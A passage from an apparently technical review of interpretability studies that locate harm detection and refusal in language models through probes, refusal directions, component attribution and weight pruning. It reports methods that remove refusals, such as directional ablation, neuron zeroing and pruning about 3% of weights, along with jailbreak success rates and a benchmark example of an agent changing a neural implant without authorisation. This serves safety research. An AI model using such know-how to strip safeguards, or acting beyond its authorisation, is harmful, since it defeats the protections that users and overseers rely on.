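| Vicuna 7B | 0.25 | 11% | 65% |

(The paper prints the figures for Mistral 7B v0.2 in the wrong columns, but its later table of success rates shows the right order.)

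The reported correlation with consistency is −0.516 for plain requests and −0.810 for jailbreaks. With only seven models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the jailbreak correlation is significant. Even that result is fragile, because Llama-3 8B almost never complies with jailbreaks and Mistral v0.2 usually does, though their consistency is similar.

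"Emotion" may also be a misleading name for what the logit lens picks up. The negative tokens include "cannot", "refused" and "illegal", and the positive ones include "sure" and "step". An appendix defines positive and negative by how the model responds, whatever the request. By this definition, the middle layers hold an early version of the reply, and the consistency score largely measures how formulaic a model's refusals are. Under the distinction Zhao and colleagues draw between harmfulness and refusal, the tokens would be a sign of refusal.

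At one middle layer, Zhou and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the last token of a malicious prompt with one from a harmless prompt. Compliance with plain malicious requests rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna 7B and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3 8B, but only from 0% to 1.7% in Llama-2 7B. Vicuna's reply therefore depends heavily on that one hidden state, while the later layers in Llama-2 seem able to recover the refusal, perhaps by attending to the request again.

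They ran no such test on the early layers, so they haven't shown that the signal their probes detect at layer 2 or 3 affects the eventual refusal. The model may not use that signal, as was the case at layer 8 of Foo and Lee's audio model.

### Harmful, or only from a different source?

A hidden state in an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 4,096 entries, enough for a classifier to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred prompts. To test for this kind of memorisation, Zhou and colleagues gave the normal prompts random labels. Average accuracy on held-out prompts was about 50% in most settings and never more than about 67%, so memorisation doesn't explain the main result.

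In a second, more worrying check, Zhou and colleagues trained the probes to tell the normal prompts written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude 3 Opus. Both sets were harmless and covered similar topics, but accuracy averaged between 94% and 97% across layers. Claude's prompts were longer, at 13.9 tokens against 9.8, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the probes relied on length or something else.

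This weakens their main result considerably. Every malicious prompt came from a published collection and every normal one from these two models, so a probe could have separated them by source instead of harm. If a probe can tell two sources of harmless prompts apart with about 95% accuracy, 95% accuracy on malicious and normal prompts is poor evidence that the model has registered harm.

Early layers do less well on some other data. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained linear probes on 3,600 prompts from a safety benchmark that includes attacks. Their accuracy was as low as 76% in early layers and peaked at 93% in later ones. The performance of final-layer probes also depends on the data. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), small neural networks that read the last layer of Llama-3.1 8B had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 99% on WildJailbreak but only 83% and 84% on two other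 datasets.

### Held-out datasets

If a probe has learned to recognise harm, it should still work on harmful requests from a collection it has never seen. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* on seven Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained an SVM on the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The SVM scored above 98% every time when tested on the same mixture of prompts it had learned from.

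The probes did much worse on new collections of requests. Those trained to distinguish ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful questions, from Alpaca's everyday instructions recognised at most 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. In six of the seven models, they classified a larger share of HarmBench as harmless than of a new set of harmless requests. Training on a different harmful set helped somewhat, but the probes still missed at least 69% of HarmBench. They had probably learned to tell questions from commands, and HarmBench consists largely of commands.

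*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a smaller drop. Its probes for separate subcategories of harm, trained on the residual stream of Llama-3.1 8B, averaged 89% on ordinary test prompts and 60% on prompts from a different distribution.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on counts of words and short phrases, without any hidden states. Most of its scores were above 95% on the original mixtures, so probes could reach their near-perfect scores from vocabulary alone.

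### Matched prompts

To find out what the probes had learned instead of harm, the same researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts correctly and labelled the rest malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts to no longer follow the original phrasing, accuracy went back up to 83% to 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words.

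Wang and colleagues conclude that probes rely on phrasing and trigger words. Their results support this well for the probes they tested, but are weaker evidence about what the models represent. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples most easily, and in these training sets no harmless prompt looked like a malicious one. The hidden states could contain a good representation of harm that the probe didn't use because phrasing and trigger words were enough.

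The remedy is to train on prompts where the easy cues don't work. Tsatsos (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using the whole of XSTest. XSTest contrasts safe prompts, such as one about killing a Python process, with unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as one about killing a person. Tsatsos trained linear probes on the hidden states of four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. Each test used a type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, both of which were left out of the probe's training data.

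The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, which is the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one. On other benchmarks not used in training, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but aren't. So the probes detect something beyond the words, but part of what they detect is still the appearance of harm.

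This is better evidence than Zhou and colleagues' that base models distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Tsatsos also applied the same probes, without retraining them, to chat and reasoning models derived from these base models. The AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Much of what the probes detect was therefore present before the models learned to refuse.

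However, the evidence doesn't extend to the early layers. Tsatsos used the training prompts to select the layer, and the median selections were layer 18 in Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 17 in Llama-3.1 8B, 40 in Qwen2.5 14B and 43 in Qwen2.5 32B, or relative depths of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. These are the layers that worked best, and earlier ones may also work. The selections are also imprecise, ranging from layer 12 to layer 23 in Llama depending on which prompts were held out. Still, when alarming words no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the signal is clearest well after the layers where Zhou and colleagues' probes already performed near their best. The early signal in those probes is more likely to reflect wording, topic or source than a judgement that the request is harmful.

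### Reasoning models: the prompt or the trace?

All of these probes read the prompt. A *reasoning model* writes a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before it answers, so whether it refuses could be settled over many more tokens. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether refusal is already settled by the end of the prompt in these models.

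For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, a model wrote five reasoning traces and then five answers from each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer from the first scores 0 while every answer from the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but zero within each trace, so the trace determines the outcome. If the outcome were determined before the trace began, holding the trace fixed would not reduce the standard deviation.

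| Model | Spread, prompt fixed | Spread, trace also fixed | Best layer, end of prompt | Best layer, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 15 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 17 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 17 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 15 | 19 |

Fixing the trace reduced the average spread in all four models and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The spread was small to begin with for Qwen3 and GPT-OSS because both models refuse many of the prompts every time, and for those prompts the experiment can't be used to determine when the decision happens.

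The researchers then looked at 32 prompts per model for which the trace clearly decided the outcome. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence was often enough to decide it. For a request about identity theft, a trace that opened by noting that someone was asking about it led to refusal in all 15 continuations, while an opening with almost the same content, phrased as the model's own attempt to work out the answer, led to nearly full compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually over the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model may have learned to imitate the form of deliberation because its developers trained it on another model's traces, though the two models also differ in size.

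Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the layers in the table with a causal test, not with probes. They computed candidate directions as differences in means between refused and answered cases, separately for the template tokens at the end of the prompt and for all the tokens of the trace. They then ablated each direction throughout the network and kept the layer whose direction reduced refusals most while leaving the answers coherent. The best directions came from relative depths of about 0.5 to 0.6 at the end of the prompt and 0.6 to 0.8 in the trace, and the two directions generally had low cosine similarity.

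Neither position was clearly better. On 24 prompts that all four models always refuse, ablating the end-of-prompt direction had the larger effect in three of the four models. On the full set of 487 test prompts, ablating the trace direction left fewer refusals in every model. Ablation also lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks, typically by 5% to 30%, so some of its effect on refusals may come from disrupting the model more generally.

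The models may still register harm while reading the prompt. The experiments measured refusal, and a model could recognise a harmful request immediately but then generate reasoning that leads it to answer.

### Agents

Harm can also appear long after the first request. An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, such as those for sending emails or making payments, and its trajectory is the record of requests, tool calls and results. A trajectory may be unsafe even if no single message looks harmful, as when an agent pays an invoice that the user only asked it to check. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, trained linear probes to detect both this kind of unsafe tool use and openly harmful content, using six benchmarks with 9,487 trajectories in total.

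The probes worked best at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1 8B. In both models the best input was the last token's hidden state joined to the average hidden state over all tokens. The layer mattered little in Qwen, where the validation macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories, out of 100) was 80.9 at layer 22 and 79.0 at the last layer. On test trajectories the probes scored 80.7 and 81.6, compared with 62.3 for the best of three *guard models*, which are separate models trained to label content as safe or unsafe.

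Jiao and Anderson's strictest control uses 180 pairs of trajectories that are identical except for the description of the tool that the agent calls. In one pair, the agent passes on a user's password. The safe version of the tool labels its two inputs "username" and "password", while the unsafe version labels them "u" and "p" with no explanation. A difference-in-means direction within Qwen3-4B scored the unsafe trajectory higher in 98% of pairs, while the guard models' own outputs did no better than chance. The figure was 54% when the researchers damaged the description of a tool that the agent never calls, so the direction doesn't respond to every damaged description. It could still represent poor documentation of the tool in use more than the danger of the action.

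The direction for unsafe tool use was nearly orthogonal to the one for harmful content, and each ranked the other's pairs less accurately than its own. So a model that registers a harmful request early may have no corresponding signal for a harmful action later.

This probe, too, does worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training in turn, the probe's average score fell from 80.7 to 62.6 in Qwen and from 81.6 to 58.3 in Llama. The best guard model scored 61.1 on the same trajectories. Readouts that combine several probes or layers did somewhat better, at 62.2 to 65.7.

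The probes can also score a trajectory before it ends. In one example, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changes them without authorisation. The probe's score was already 0.81, above the alarm threshold of 0.5, when the trajectory contained only the patient's request. Jiao and Anderson point out that similar requests appear in trajectories where the agent goes on to refuse, so an alarm at that point would also stop agents that would have refused.

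In some of the benchmarks, other models, including GPT-4o, produced the trajectories, and Qwen or Llama only processed them afterwards. Layer 22 is where a probe can best detect an unsafe trajectory in the model processing it. The model that produced the trajectory may have registered the danger at a different layer, or not at all.

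## Which parts of the network produce the refusal direction, and is any one layer necessary?

A hidden state is a running sum of the vectors that different parts of the network add. Probes and refusal directions measure this sum as a whole, so a strong reading at layer 14 may come from a vector that an attention block added at layer 8. To find the source, researchers split the hidden state into these vectors, then remove some of them and check whether the model still refuses.

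### Splitting a projection into shares

The usual tool for this is *direct feature attribution*. If each component $c$ writes a vector $o_c$, the hidden state $x$ is the sum of these vectors. Its projection on a unit direction $\hat r$ is then the sum of their projections:

$$\hat r \cdot x = \sum_c \hat r \cdot o_c$$

Each term on the right is the contribution of one component, which can be a whole attention block, a single head, an MLP or one neuron. Arditi and colleagues used this method to identify the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B that write most strongly to the refusal direction on harmful instructions.

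Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and only three components have written to the stream:

| Component | Writes on a harmful prompt | Share | Writes on a harmless prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention block A | (5, 0) | 3.0 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| MLP B | (1, 3) | 3.0 | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| MLP C | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | (−2, 1) | −0.4 |
| Sum | (4, 4) | 5.6 | (0, 4) | 3.2 |

On the harmful prompt, A and B contribute equally to the projection and C slightly reduces it. But the difference of 2.4 between the two prompts comes entirely from A. If the model refuses whenever the projection is above 4, it refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one. Removing B's contribution lowers the harmful prompt's projection to 2.6, so the refusal depends on B even though B doesn't help distinguish the prompts.

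Direct attribution misses any effect that passes through a later component. Suppose an earlier head writes (4, −3), which projects onto the refusal direction as 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The head's share is zero, but A may be unable to detect the harmful request without that vector. The method would then attribute the whole signal to A, even though it depends on both.

### Ten to thirteen components that carry most of the effect

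A direction read at the input of layer $l$, counting from 0, has $2l + 1$ possible writers. These are the embedding, plus an attention block and an MLP in each of the $l$ earlier layers. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, asked how many of these writers matter. (Siu also led the work on COSMIC.)

For each of four models they chose the layer where ablating the difference in means, at that one point in the stream, stopped the most refusals. The relative depth of this layer is between about 0.43 and 0.53. They then ablated the direction from the outputs of individual components instead. They began with all the writers and spared them one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least, until sparing another would have lowered the attack success rate by more than 5 percentage points. The components still being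 ablated at that point formed the subset:

| Model | Direction read at layer | Possible writers | Size of subset | Attention blocks in subset | MLPs in subset | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 27 | 13 (48%) | 4, 6, 9–11 | 4, 6–12 | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19 | 39 | 11 (28%) | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 6, 12, 14–18 | 90.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14 | 29 | 11 (38%) | 9, 13 | 4, 6–13 | 96.5% |
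| Mistral Small 3.2 | 17 | 35 | 10 (29%) | 8, 11 | 9–16 | 100.5% |

The last column compares the attack success rate with the rate from ablating the stream itself. In every model, the selected MLPs include an unbroken run ending at the layer just before the reading point. The subsets are small mainly because they leave out the earliest layers and most of the attention blocks.

Attention blocks make the largest individual contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. This fits the earlier argument that attention must carry information from the request to the last token. The MLPs mostly write along the direction by similar amounts on both kinds of prompt, like B in the example. That may explain why, in Qwen3, sparing the MLP at layer 12 or layer 14 from the ablation lowers the attack success rate by about 10 points, even though both have negative shares of the difference.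 A component with a negative share writes less along the direction on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but it could still push both towards refusal.

The subsets account for 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, and many other components each contribute a small share of the rest. The subsets are also not unique. At more than half the steps of the search, two or more components were about equally dispensable, so Siu and colleagues repeated the search, choosing among them at random. For each model, between 8 and 12 components appeared in every run. In Phi-4-mini, another nine appeared in some runs but not others, though the attack success rate hardly changed. The layer lists are therefore good evidence that a region of the network matters, but weaker evidence for any individual layer in it.

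Their claim that refusal is also sparse within the hidden state is less convincing. The largest 51% to 54% of the direction's entries hold 95% of its squared length, and an ablation that reads only those entries keeps most of its effect. But in a vector whose entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 55% or so also hold 95% of the squared length. As a control, they rotated the direction at random, and it then had little effect on refusals. But rotation produces a different direction, which would probably have little effect even with all its entries in use.

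### Neurons that change with safety training

An MLP's output is also a sum, with one vector per neuron, so the search can go further. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared neurons before and after safety training. They trained Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then trained a copy of each to prefer harmless answers. Both versions processed the same prompts and responses. Each neuron received a change score, the root mean square difference between its activations $a_i$ and $a'_i$ in the two versions over $T$ response tokens:

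$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i(t) - a'_i(t)\big)^2}$$

To test whether the high-scoring neurons matter, they copied activations from the safer version into the less safe one as it wrote its answer. They repeated this at every token because each new token changes the text that both versions process. A separate model rated the answers for harmfulness, and copying the top 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of the safer version's score. Those neurons make up 5.7% of the total in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Copying random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no effect, so the result doesn't come just from choosing the right layers.

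The 90% figure seems to compare final scores, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. On the main benchmark, the method recovered all of the improvement from safety training in Llama-2, 97% in Mistral and 81% in Gemma. On HarmBench, it recovered 71% to 82%.

Training changed the models only by rescaling the activations of MLP neurons, so the whole improvement had to come from neurons. The result shows that a small share of them accounts for most of the improvement, but not that neurons matter more than attention in an ordinary aligned model. Chen and colleagues also found that many of these "safety neurons" matter for helpfulness, with different activation patterns.

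*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, May 2026) compares prompts instead of models. The study recorded MLP activations at the last token of harmful and benign prompts, then selected the 0.1% of neurons whose average activation differed most between the two sets, after excluding neurons that are highly active on almost any prompt. Setting these neurons to zero cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests by more than half in six of eight Llama and Qwen models, including a drop from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5 7B. In the other two models, the rate fell by 44% and 36%.

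Herring and colleagues present zeroing these neurons as gentler than steering the residual stream. When they steered the stream with a difference vector at full strength, six of the eight models produced highly repetitive text and average MMLU accuracy fell almost to zero. Zeroing the neurons changed average MMLU accuracy by less than a point. But Arditi and colleagues' directional ablation also intervenes on the residual stream, and it barely affected MMLU scores. The damage therefore seems to come from applying a large vector rather than from intervening on the stream.

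The study is also poor evidence about which layers produce the refusal direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, 87% of the 200 highest-ranked neurons for refusal are in the last three of 16 layers, but so are 86.5% of those for a task about capital cities and 82.5% of those for one about subject-verb agreement. The base model shows the same concentration. A plausible cause is that raw differences favour layers with larger activations. Herring and colleagues say that the refusal direction breaks down into these few neurons, but they didn't measure the neurons' output along that direction.

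### From detecting harm to refusing

Chu and colleagues propose an order in which the components act. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ only in a harmful word, such as "bomb" in place of "model". *Detection heads* are the attention heads whose attention from the last token shifts most towards the harmful word. *Refusal heads* are those that write most strongly along the refusal direction while the model answers, and *safety neurons* are the MLP neurons that do the same. Chen and colleagues use "safety neurons" for neurons chosen by a different test. Detection heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, and refusal heads are in the late layers.

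Removing detection heads or safety neurons reduced what the refusal heads wrote along the direction, while removing as many random components had little effect. In a second test they swapped only the detection heads' output between the two prompts of a pair, leaving everything upstream unchanged. The figures below show how much of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution this swap explained:

| Model | Neutral output placed in harmful run | Harmful output placed in neutral run |
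|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

The effect is larger in the second column for every model, as we would expect if the harm signal reaches the refusal heads by several routes. Supplying the signal through one route may be enough to trigger much of the response, whereas blocking that route still leaves the others open.

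Llama-3 looks like an exception, and Chu and colleagues suggest that its pathway is more diffuse or partly bypasses the refusal heads. Strengthening Llama-3's detection heads raised its share of safe responses under an automated attack from 72% to 97%, while strengthening its refusal heads raised it to 92%. This supports the bypass explanation and suggests that the detection heads affect the output mostly through other components.

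The refusal heads' late position may not show where refusal originates. Chu and colleagues computed their direction from the hidden states of finished answers, averaged over every token, so it partly reflects how the text of refusals differs from that of helpful replies. A high-scoring head could be helping to word a refusal that earlier computation had already determined.

Two other studies suggest that late layers do shape the wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits Gemma 2 9B's refusal direction into parts and looks for interpretable features in each. In one part, the leading features at layer 9 concern procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 concern apologies and safety warnings. Ablating that part at layer 31 reduced formal refusals from 100% to 75% of answers to harmful prompts. Another 15% of answers changed the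 subject without openly refusing, so counting only formal refusals would overstate how much refusal was lost.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts, each with one prompt to refuse for safety, one to refuse for lack of knowledge, and a similar answerable prompt for each. In three aligned models and further-trained versions of them, the two refusal directions were most alike at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.50, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. Features specific to one kind of refusal emerged mainly in the upper layers. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The depth of greatest similarity is only indirect evidence for when the model commits, because the two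 directions can be alike at a layer where the outcome isn't yet settled.

### Fresh outputs and the accumulated stream

Splitting the stream into separate outputs also lets researchers choose where to compute a direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* compares directions computed from a block's output, before the model adds it to the stream, with directions computed from the stream after the addition. Bosco and Srinivasan tested both kinds on transformers and on models that replace some or all attention with other ways of moving information between tokens.

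Bosco and Srinivasan added each direction during a jailbreak to see whether it would restore refusals. In Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, the jailbreak normally succeeds 98% of the time. Adding a direction computed from the block's output lowered this to 6%, whether they added it at that output or in the residual stream. In Mistral 7B, the success rate fell from 98% to 15% when they added the direction at the block's output and to 23% when they added it in the residual stream. They conclude that it doesn't matter where the direction is added, because the confidence intervals overlap. But with only 100 prompts per condition, the overlap doesn't rule out a modest difference in Mistral.

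Directions computed from the accumulated stream did much worse at the same strength, with success rates of 100% and 48%. Many of Falcon-Mamba's answers had broken down into repetitive text, which the judge counted as compliance. The stream directions likely did worse because the difference in means there includes every difference between the two sets of prompts that earlier layers have recorded, even those unrelated to refusal. Fresh outputs may give cleaner directions, but stream directions can also work. Arditi and colleagues used them to control refusal in 13 models, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that theirs worked within a narrow range of lower strengths.

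The results are also evidence against a special role for attention. In the transformers, directions from MLP outputs worked equally well. Zamba2 7B combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which use selective scans. Ablating a refusal direction at the Mamba outputs raised compliance with harmful requests from 8.9% to 93.3%, but ablating one at the attention outputs raised it only to 16.7%. The type of component that carries refusal can therefore differ between architectures.

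### Sparing a layer and removing a layer

If several components write the refusal direction, the model may not need any one of them. A forum post from July 2026 reports a simple test of this, though it covers only Llama 3.1 8B, hasn't been peer reviewed and counts refusals by keyword matching. In this test, layer 12's direction was the most effective. Ablating it at all 32 layers gave an attack success rate of 97% on 100 harmful requests. Ablating each layer's own direction at that layer also gave 97%, and doing the same at every layer except layer 12 gave 98%.

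The last comparison doesn't test the author's conclusion that no single layer is necessary for refusal. It shows that ablating layer 12 isn't necessary to suppress refusal when the other 31 layers are also ablated. Any signal left at layer 12 loses its component along a similar direction at the next layer. To test whether layer 12 is necessary for refusal, the author would have to remove that layer's contribution, leave the others intact and check whether the model still refuses.

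A signal can be easiest to use at one layer without depending on any single component that contributes to it. Suppose that on a harmful prompt, four components, one in each of layers 8 to 11, each write 2 units along the refusal direction, and later layers produce a refusal if the projection at the input of layer 12 is above 5. The total is 8, so removing one component's contribution would leave 6, still enough for a refusal if the other contributions don't change.

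- The direction is strongest at the input of layer 12, though layer 12 has written none of it.
- Removing any one component's contribution leaves 6 units, so the model still refuses.
- Ablating the stream at the input of layer 12 leaves 0, so it complies.
- Ablating the outputs of all four components but one leaves 2, so sparing one doesn't bring the refusal back.
- Ablating only two outputs leaves 4, which is just enough to stop the refusal. Sparing either of them then restores it.

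Siu and colleagues' results fit this pattern closely. When they ablated a large set of components that write the refusal direction, sparing any one of them made almost no difference. After they cut the set down, sparing a single component often restored many refusals. A component's apparent importance can therefore depend on how many others the experimenter ablates.

They also tested necessity more directly by ablating the direction from the outputs of the components outside each subset. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating it from all 14 excluded writers, more than half of the possible writers, produced an attack success rate of only 1.6%, so the model kept refusing. In Phi-4-mini, the rate was 3.3% with 18 writers ablated. No component in either excluded group is therefore necessary as a direct writer, although some contribute to the direction.

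In the same test, 17.8% of harmful requests got through in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen3, even though all 11 components of Qwen3's main subset were still active. Siu and colleagues interpret this as greater redundancy, but redundancy should help a model keep refusing after it loses some components. Qwen3 seems instead to spread the signal over more components and to tolerate losing less of it.

In the example, removing one component doesn't change how much the others write, but in a real network the others can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) knocked out attention layers in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. Another attention layer often increased its effect, while MLPs that normally work against the prediction did so less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the output token's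 score. The experiment tested ordinary text prediction in an early model, so the 70% figure may not apply to refusals. Still, a component can contribute a lot in the intact network even if knocking it out causes only a small drop.

Part of the compensation may be purely mechanical. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to the rescaling of the hidden state before each block. Removing a large vector usually shortens the hidden state, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains. The same review describes a way to find backup components by removing the main ones and then measuring which others have become more important.

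Intervening at a single layer can stop most refusals even when several components redundantly write the refusal direction. Siu and colleagues' published ratios imply that ablating the direction at one point in the residual stream, at the best layer, made their four models comply with roughly 85% to 96% of harmful test prompts. The ablation acts on the sum of what the earlier layers have written, so it can stop a refusal that would survive the loss of any one component. It should work best after most of these components have contributed and before later layers have used the result. This could also explain the large effect Foo and Lee found at layer 16 of an audio model.

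None of these experiments shows that a whole layer is dispensable. Removing the part of an output along the refusal direction leaves the rest of the output in place, including vectors that later components may need to recognise harm. A stricter test would replace everything a layer adds to the residual stream on a harmful prompt, at every token position, with what it adds on a matched harmless prompt.

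## How does weight-based attribution locate safety?

Researchers usually use gradients to estimate how changing each weight would affect how often the model refuses. Measuring this directly would mean changing and restoring the weights one at a time, which is impractical because Llama-3 8B has about 8 billion of them.

### Estimating the effect of removing a weight

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used two scores from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting its less important weights. They computed these scores on harmful AdvBench requests paired with Llama-2 7B's own refusals, so that a high score would indicate a weight that matters for refusing.

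The first score, SNIP, starts from the loss $\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$, which is low when the model is likely to give that refusal. For the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix $W$, the score is

$$I_{\text{SNIP}}(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x \left| W_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

Deleting a weight changes it by $-W_{ij}$, and multiplying this change by the gradient gives an estimate of the change in loss. For a weight of 0.5, deletion raises the loss by about 0.2 if the gradient is −0.4, making the refusal less likely, and lowers it by about 0.2 if the gradient is +0.4, making the refusal more likely. The score is 0.2 in both cases because the absolute value discards the sign, so a high score doesn't show whether a weight supports refusals or works against them.

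The second score, Wanda, needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of the input that reaches it:

$$I_{\text{Wanda}}(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over all the response tokens. If a weight of 0.5 receives inputs of 3 and 4 on two tokens, the length of (3, 4) is 5 and the score is 2.5. The score estimates how much the matrix's own output would change without the weight. It doesn't measure what later layers do with that output, so a weight can score highly without affecting whether the model refuses.

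Wei and colleagues call individual weights "neurons". In most other work, a neuron is a whole row or column of weights.

### Subtracting the weights that matter for everything

A model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it, so the weights that score highest on refusals include many that the model needs for language in general. When Wei and colleagues removed the top-scoring weights from Llama-2 7B, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tasks offer two options and three offer four, so the model had lost essentially all of its measured ability. Its attack success rate is also hard to interpret, because Wei and colleagues count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is nonsense.

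Their solution was to compute the same scores on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, after filtering out anything related to safety. They then took the top $q$% of weights for safety and subtracted the top $p$% for utility:

$$S(p, q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) - S^{\text{utility}}(p)$$

They rank the weights separately in each row of each matrix. For example, in a row of 100 weights with $p = q = 5$, each list has five weights. If three weights are on both lists, the other two on the safety list count as safety-critical.

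With this subtraction and SNIP scores, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the ASR to nearly 100%, both in normal use and under two kinds of attack, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. This is good evidence that a small set of weights can account for refusals. The loss of utility is larger than it may seem, though, because a drop in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues also searched over many values of $p$ and $q$ and report the best trade-offs, so the 3% is the size of one sufficient set and doesn't measure everything involved in safety. They found a similar share, about 2.5%, with a method that removes directions from each matrix's output instead of individual weights.

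A reverse test supports the scores. When the weights that scored lowest for safety were removed, the model became slightly more resistant to attack and its accuracy stayed above 0.5. Removing 10% of the weights at random was enough to push it below 0.5.

Wei and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. More than half of these probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the best probes weakened refusals less than the subtraction method did for the same loss in the model's accuracy. Probes can detect harm in most of the heads, so a probe's high accuracy does little to identify the heads that refusal depends on.

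The subtraction method reveals little about depth because every row contributes the same share of its weights to the safety list. Layers can differ only in how much their safety weights overlap with the utility list. Wei and colleagues found less overlap in the MLPs than in the attention blocks, so safety is easier to separate from general ability in the MLPs. The attention blocks may still matter just as much for refusing.

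### Neurons found by deactivation

Yiran Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, score whole rows or columns of the weight matrices. As Qi and colleagues describe the method, it deactivates one neuron $N$ at a time and measures how far the hidden state moves:

$$I(N, x) = \lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2$$

If deactivating a neuron changes the hidden state from (4, 3) to (1, −1), the difference is (−3, −4), and the neuron's score is the length of that difference, 5. The method keeps the highest-scoring neurons in each matrix and repeats this for every harmful prompt in a set. The neurons it keeps consistently across prompts form the safety region. Li, Su and colleagues report that removing these neurons greatly weakened safety in the original experiments, and training only these neurons on safety data improved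 safety.

The score measures how much a neuron contributes to the hidden state, whether or not that contribution relates to harm. A neuron that handles basic grammar could be selected for every prompt, harmful or harmless. This method therefore needs a comparison with harmless prompts at least as much as SNIP does. The neurons Chen and colleagues found by contrasting activations had at least changed with safety training.

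Li, Su and colleagues also fix in advance the number of neurons they select from each matrix. In their tests, they use the same numbers at every layer: 1,000 for the query, key and value matrices and 2,000 for the two MLP matrices. As with Wei and colleagues' ranking, this largely prevents any layer from standing out.

### From deleting weights to shifting them

Qi and colleagues' Expected Safety Impact (ESI) ranks weights across the whole model. It starts from the model's *expected safety*, the average safety score $s(y)$ of its responses $y$ to harmful prompts $x$:

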